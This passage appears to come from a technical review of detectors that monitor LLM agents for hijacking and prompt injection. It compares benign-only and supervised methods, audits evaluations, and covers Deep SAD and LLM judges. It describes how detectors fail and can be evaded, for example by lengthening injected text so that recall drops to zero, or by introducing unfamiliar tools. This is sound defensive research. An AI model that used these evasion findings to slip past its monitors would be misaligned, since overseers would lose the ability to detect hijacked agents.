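The K⁴ detector trains only on benign data. It converts each window of 320 log lines to a vector and compares it with nearby benign windows. It summarises the comparison in four numbers, one of which is how many benign windows have the new window in their neighbourhood. A one-class detector then scores those four numbers.

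| Detector | Training data | AUROC, HDFS | AUROC, BGL | AUROC, Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K⁴ | Benign only | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| DeepLog, an LSTM that predicts the next event | Benign only | 0.697 | 0.896 | 0.500 |
| LogRobust, an LSTM classifier | Labelled | 0.501 | 0.946 | 0.501 |
| LLM-AD, a fine-tuned language model | Labelled | 0.500 | 0.341 | 0.500 |

The results are doubtful evidence that labels are unnecessary. It is hard to believe that a classifier trained on labelled anomalies would do no better than chance on two of the three collections. Chen and colleagues reran the older detectors themselves and divided the logs their own way, which may not have suited those detectors. They also chose K⁴'s best configuration for each collection by its AUROC, which requires labels.

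The overlap between windows is another reason for doubt. A new window starts every five lines, so neighbouring windows share 315 of their 320 lines. Unless the training and test windows come from separate stretches of the log, many benign test windows will be near-copies of training windows.

*A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion about BGL. Its own unsupervised method performed poorly on that dataset, as did an isolation forest and DeepLog. It concluded that the anomalies closely resemble normal lines and that weak or full supervision would work better. Chen and colleagues' use of windows may explain part of the disagreement. They count a window as anomalous if any of its 320 lines is, and a burst of fault messages is much easier to detect than a single line. These studies do not settle whether labels help on host data.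 A fair test would run both kinds of detector on the same system calls, with tuned settings for each.

### Rare attacks in tests of agent detectors

Published tests of agent detectors contain a much higher proportion of attacks than real use does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited 11 evaluations, including those of TraceAegis and Trajectory Guard. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. No evaluation varied that share, and six had no test on a second benchmark or source. The audit was not a systematic review and may have missed relevant work.

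To measure the consequences, they tested detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent runs recorded as tool calls, not host events. They trained only supervised detectors and set each one's threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released prompt for having a language model judge whether each action serves the user's request. For AlignmentCheck, they used its own decision rule. The last column shows results assuming that 2% of sessions are attacks.

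| Detector | Evidence | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | Ten totals, such as the number of calls and the average length of tool results | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 0.054 |
| Combined model | The same totals and a count for each tool | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 0.076 |
| Recurrent network | The same totals and the order of tools | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 0.238 |
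| Text model | All text, including the injected instructions | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | At least 0.77 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | The request and the agent's actions | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 0.073 |

At a precision of 0.076, the combined model would give an analyst about 12 false alerts for every real one, despite its high AUROC of 0.879.

Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the test includes. AgentDrift has ordinary benign runs and "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At 2% prevalence, the combined model's precision is 0.117 with only ordinary benign runs and 0.039 with only hard negatives. Papers that report precision rarely give enough detail to adjust for this.

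### Unfamiliar tools

Abbasi and colleagues then hid the names of some tools at test time to simulate an agent receiving tools absent from the training data. The detector with the best AUROC on familiar tools performed worst in this test.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False positive rate, all known | False positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
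| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |

The rankings reversed when roughly half the tool calls used familiar tools. A similar reversal occurred when Abbasi and colleagues removed a whole area of work, such as email or coding, from the training data.

The cause is how each model represents new tools. The combined model has a count for each known tool, so a session with only new tools has zeros in every position. Few training sessions looked like that, and the zeros happened to multiply the model's estimated odds of an attack by five to seven. The recurrent network represents every new tool with the same "unknown" symbol, which never occurred in training, so the network's response to it was essentially arbitrary.

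Randomly replacing 20% of the tool names with "unknown" during training largely fixed the recurrent network's trouble with unfamiliar tools. Its AUROC with no familiar tools rose from 0.674 to 0.794, its false positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%, and it lost no accuracy on familiar tools.

Thresholds are harder to fix. Another detector reads each step as text, so it has no "unknown" symbol. Its false positive rate was 0.1% on familiar areas of work, but rose to as much as 11% when Abbasi and colleagues held out an area. In banking, its recall fell to 35%. Resetting thresholds with 200 unlabelled sessions from the new area reduced the combined model's false alarms, but it still flagged 22% to 31% of harmless sessions, and the recurrent network's recall fell to between 12% and 27%.

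### A second benchmark

All the detectors trained on AgentDrift performed at about chance on AgentDojo, the benchmark for prompt injection, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. The same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues trained them on other AgentDojo tasks, so the attacks were detectable.

Both collections contain accidental clues that separate attacks from benign runs. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appears in 74% of benign training runs but 5% of attacks. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of successful attacks and in no benign run, so a search for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. A detector can score almost perfectly by learning these clues without learning how a hijacked agent behaves.

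Attackers can also control some of the clues. The behaviour model relied heavily on the length of tool results, which tended to be shorter in AgentDrift's attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the text carrying the injection, the combined model's recall fell from 77% to 3% and the recurrent network's fell to zero. They did not test whether the longer injections would still deceive an agent.

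AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark's data, transferred well. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, its precision at 2% prevalence was only 0.096 with Llama. With Sonnet, precision was 0.320 on AgentDojo and 0.054 on AgentDrift. Meta developed the prompt and tested it on AgentDojo, so the transfer result may be somewhat optimistic.

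The study tested transfer in only one direction between one pair of benchmarks, and most of the AgentDojo attacks come from one older model, GPT-4o. Holding out one area of work within AgentDojo did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the behaviour model and the combined model. The failure to transfer is clear, but the study cannot show which difference between the benchmarks caused it.

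### Random splits

A detector can also score highly by recognising the task rather than the attack. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained supervised detectors on agent sessions from RAS-Eval, which has 80 tasks, 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacks. He first split the sessions at random, then split them again by task so that no task appeared in both training and test data.

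| Evidence | AUROC, random split | AUROC, split by task |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, a code for the arguments and the length of results | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of the arguments and results | 0.992 | 0.891 |

With a random split, the detector can learn which tools and arguments belong to each task and whether that task's sessions were mostly attacks, none of which helps on a new task.

Abbasi and colleagues found no such inflation on AgentDrift. A model using only tool counts scored 0.777 on the ordinary split and 0.788 on unseen tasks. In AgentDrift, tasks in the same area of work share the same tools, so tool names give little information about the task. Splitting by task is therefore necessary, but it may miss problems that appear only when the tools also change.

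### Which failures also affect unsupervised detectors

When attacks are rare, any detector with even a low false positive rate can raise more false alarms than true ones. Harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as authorised security work, is probably a bigger problem for unsupervised detectors, because they have no labelled examples to learn the difference from.

Unfamiliar tools would affect an unsupervised detector differently because it has no learned attack class toward which they could push a session. It could flag every session with a new tool, raising benign and malicious scores alike. If its features omit unknown tools, it could miss an attack that uses one. *GRASP* (2026), a study of provenance detectors on ordinary hosts, found that events involving executables absent from training could go largely undetected, even though the established systems it tested learn only from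 benign activity. Randomly masking names during training might also help unsupervised detectors, but Abbasi and colleagues tested it only on supervised ones.

Thresholds set without labels can fail, as they did when Dubey moved his monitor to agents with a different language model, but recalibrating the monitor on the new agents helped a great deal. The main practical advantage of benign-only training is that an operator can retrain on local sessions without waiting for local attacks.

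Accidental clues can inflate unsupervised results as well. AgentDojo's five attack phrases never appear in benign runs, so a detector that flags unfamiliar text would find them without any labels. Random splits are likely to produce unrealistically low false positive rates, because the benign test sessions repeat tasks from the baseline. A benign-only detector therefore needs testing on unseen tasks as much as a supervised one does.

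### How many labels help

ADBench, published by Han, Hu and colleagues in 2022, compared 30 detection algorithms on 57 data sets, and its results strongly support using even a few labels. No unsupervised algorithm was statistically better than the others, and with labels for only 1% of the anomalies, most partly supervised methods beat the best unsupervised one. The data came from fields such as medicine and finance, and none came from AI agents.

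Zavrak has since tested detection on agent sessions with different shares of labels. He compared a supervised network with one trained first on benign sessions and then on the same labels. The table gives AUROC on unseen RAS-Eval tasks.

| Share of labels used | Supervised from the start | Benign sessions first, then labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.584 | 0.547 |
| 5% | 0.707 | 0.556 |
| 10% | 0.800 | 0.686 |
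| 50% | 0.929 | 0.914 |
| 100% | 0.944 | 0.939 |

Learning first from benign sessions gave no advantage, and detection barely beat chance with 1% of the labels. In RAS-Eval, 10% of the training labels is roughly 350 sessions, about 300 of them attacks. Few operators have that many confirmed attacks, whereas most have thousands of benign sessions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of adding 20 attacks to a large benign baseline.

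### Adding labels to a one-class model

Deep SAD, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues introduced in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2020), is designed for that situation. A neural network *φ* maps each session to a point, and training pulls ordinary sessions toward a fixed centre *c* while pushing labelled attacks away. It minimises

(1/(*n* + *m*)) Σ ‖*φ*(*xᵢ*) − *c*‖² + (*a*/(*n* + *m*)) Σ (‖*φ*(*zⱼ*) − *c*‖²)^*yⱼ* + (*λ*/2)‖*W*‖².

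The first sum covers *n* unlabelled sessions *xᵢ*, and the second covers *m* labelled sessions *zⱼ*. The label *yⱼ* is 1 for a benign session and −1 for an attack. *a* sets the weight of the labelled sessions, and the last term keeps the network's weights *W* small.

1. The designer passes the data through the network once and fixes *c* near the average output.
2. Training moves unlabelled and labelled benign sessions toward *c*, because their squared distances add to the total.
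3. The exponent of −1 turns an attack's squared distance into its reciprocal. An attack at a squared distance of 0.1 adds 10, and one at 4 adds only 0.25, so training moves attacks outward.
4. The anomaly score of a new session is its distance from *c*.

If there are no labelled sessions, the second sum disappears and the method becomes an ordinary one-class model. Labelled sessions can teach it which departures from the centre matter. It still doesn't assume that future attacks will resemble past ones, because an attack can lie in any direction from the centre.

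The choice of *a* matters when labels are few. With 10,000 unlabelled sessions, 20 labelled attacks and *a* = 1, the attacks may have little influence. Raising *a* to 50 gives them the weight of 1,000 sessions, but the network may then memorise the 20 attacks. The original experiments used images and standard tabular data, not agents' host events.

### Feedback, synthetic attacks and judges

Analysts' verdicts on alerts are another source of labels. Each day, the detector ranks the sessions, an analyst reviews the top 20, and the detector adjusts to the verdicts. An isolation forest, for example, can give less weight to the splits that isolated false alarms and more to those that isolated real attacks. A month of reviews would produce 600 labels, including about 48 attacks if precision is 8%.

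These labels come only from sessions that already scored high, so the detector cannot learn from them to recognize attacks that look ordinary. Reviewing a few low-scoring sessions at random helps very little. If one in 1,000 low-scoring sessions is an attack, an analyst who checks two a day will find one every 500 days on average. Feedback can also suppress alerts about real attacks. For example, if the analyst repeatedly marks package installations as harmless, the detector may stop flagging a tampered package.

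Synthetic attacks can supply any number of labelled examples. FastLogAD, a detector for server logs, replaces parts of normal logs with text from a language model and trains a second model to recognise the altered versions. In Chen and colleagues' tests, its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.51 on all three collections, where 0.5 is chance level, although their other baseline results are a reason to treat these figures with caution. AgentDrift provides stronger evidence that training on synthetic attacks can fail, since detectors trained on thousands of its attacks learned nothing that transferred to AgentDojo. Synthetic attacks are probably more useful when the operator runs them on its own agents and tools, alongside benign runs of the same tasks. Some kinds of attack should be kept out of training and used for testing.

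An unsupervised filter can also choose sessions for a supervised model or a language-model judge to review, as in the two-stage reviews described earlier. The filter's threshold can be lower than it would be for direct alerts, since the second stage should remove many of the extra false alarms. A supervised model needs labels for sessions the filter has flagged, because it has to recognise the benign ones among them.

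A language model can work with few or no labels, although labelled examples in the prompt improved the Qwen models' results on ACE. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) tested three language models, fixed rules and a statistical detector on login records from a controlled testbed. Llama 3.1 gave the best combination of detection and reliably formatted answers. The study tested each method separately, so it does not measure how well a statistical filter and a language model would work together.

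### Choosing a method

A detector trained only on benign sessions is the better choice when an operator has no confirmed attacks to train on and its agents do narrow, repetitive work. It is also better when tools or models change so often that old attack labels stop being useful, provided the operator retrains the detector on local sessions after each change. In both cases, someone must have time to review the harmless but unfamiliar behavior it flags.

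A supervised detector is better when the operator has hundreds of confirmed attacks from its own agents and expects similar ones, the agents' tools are stable, and the detector has passed a test on unseen tasks. Its lower false positive rate then makes its alerts much more useful. If the main concern is an entirely new kind of attack, the operator should also keep an unsupervised score and reserve some review time for what it flags.

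If an operator has only a few dozen confirmed attacks, Deep SAD or labelled examples in a language model's prompt are more promising than an ordinary classifier, though there is no strong evidence that either works on host events. For a coding agent with broad permissions, a language-model judge that reads the user's request is likely to improve detection more than additional labels for system calls would, because the same command can be harmless in one task and harmful in another. Using such a judge requires that the operator be allowed to inspect its agents' sessions, and be able to pay for the model and tolerate the delay it adds.
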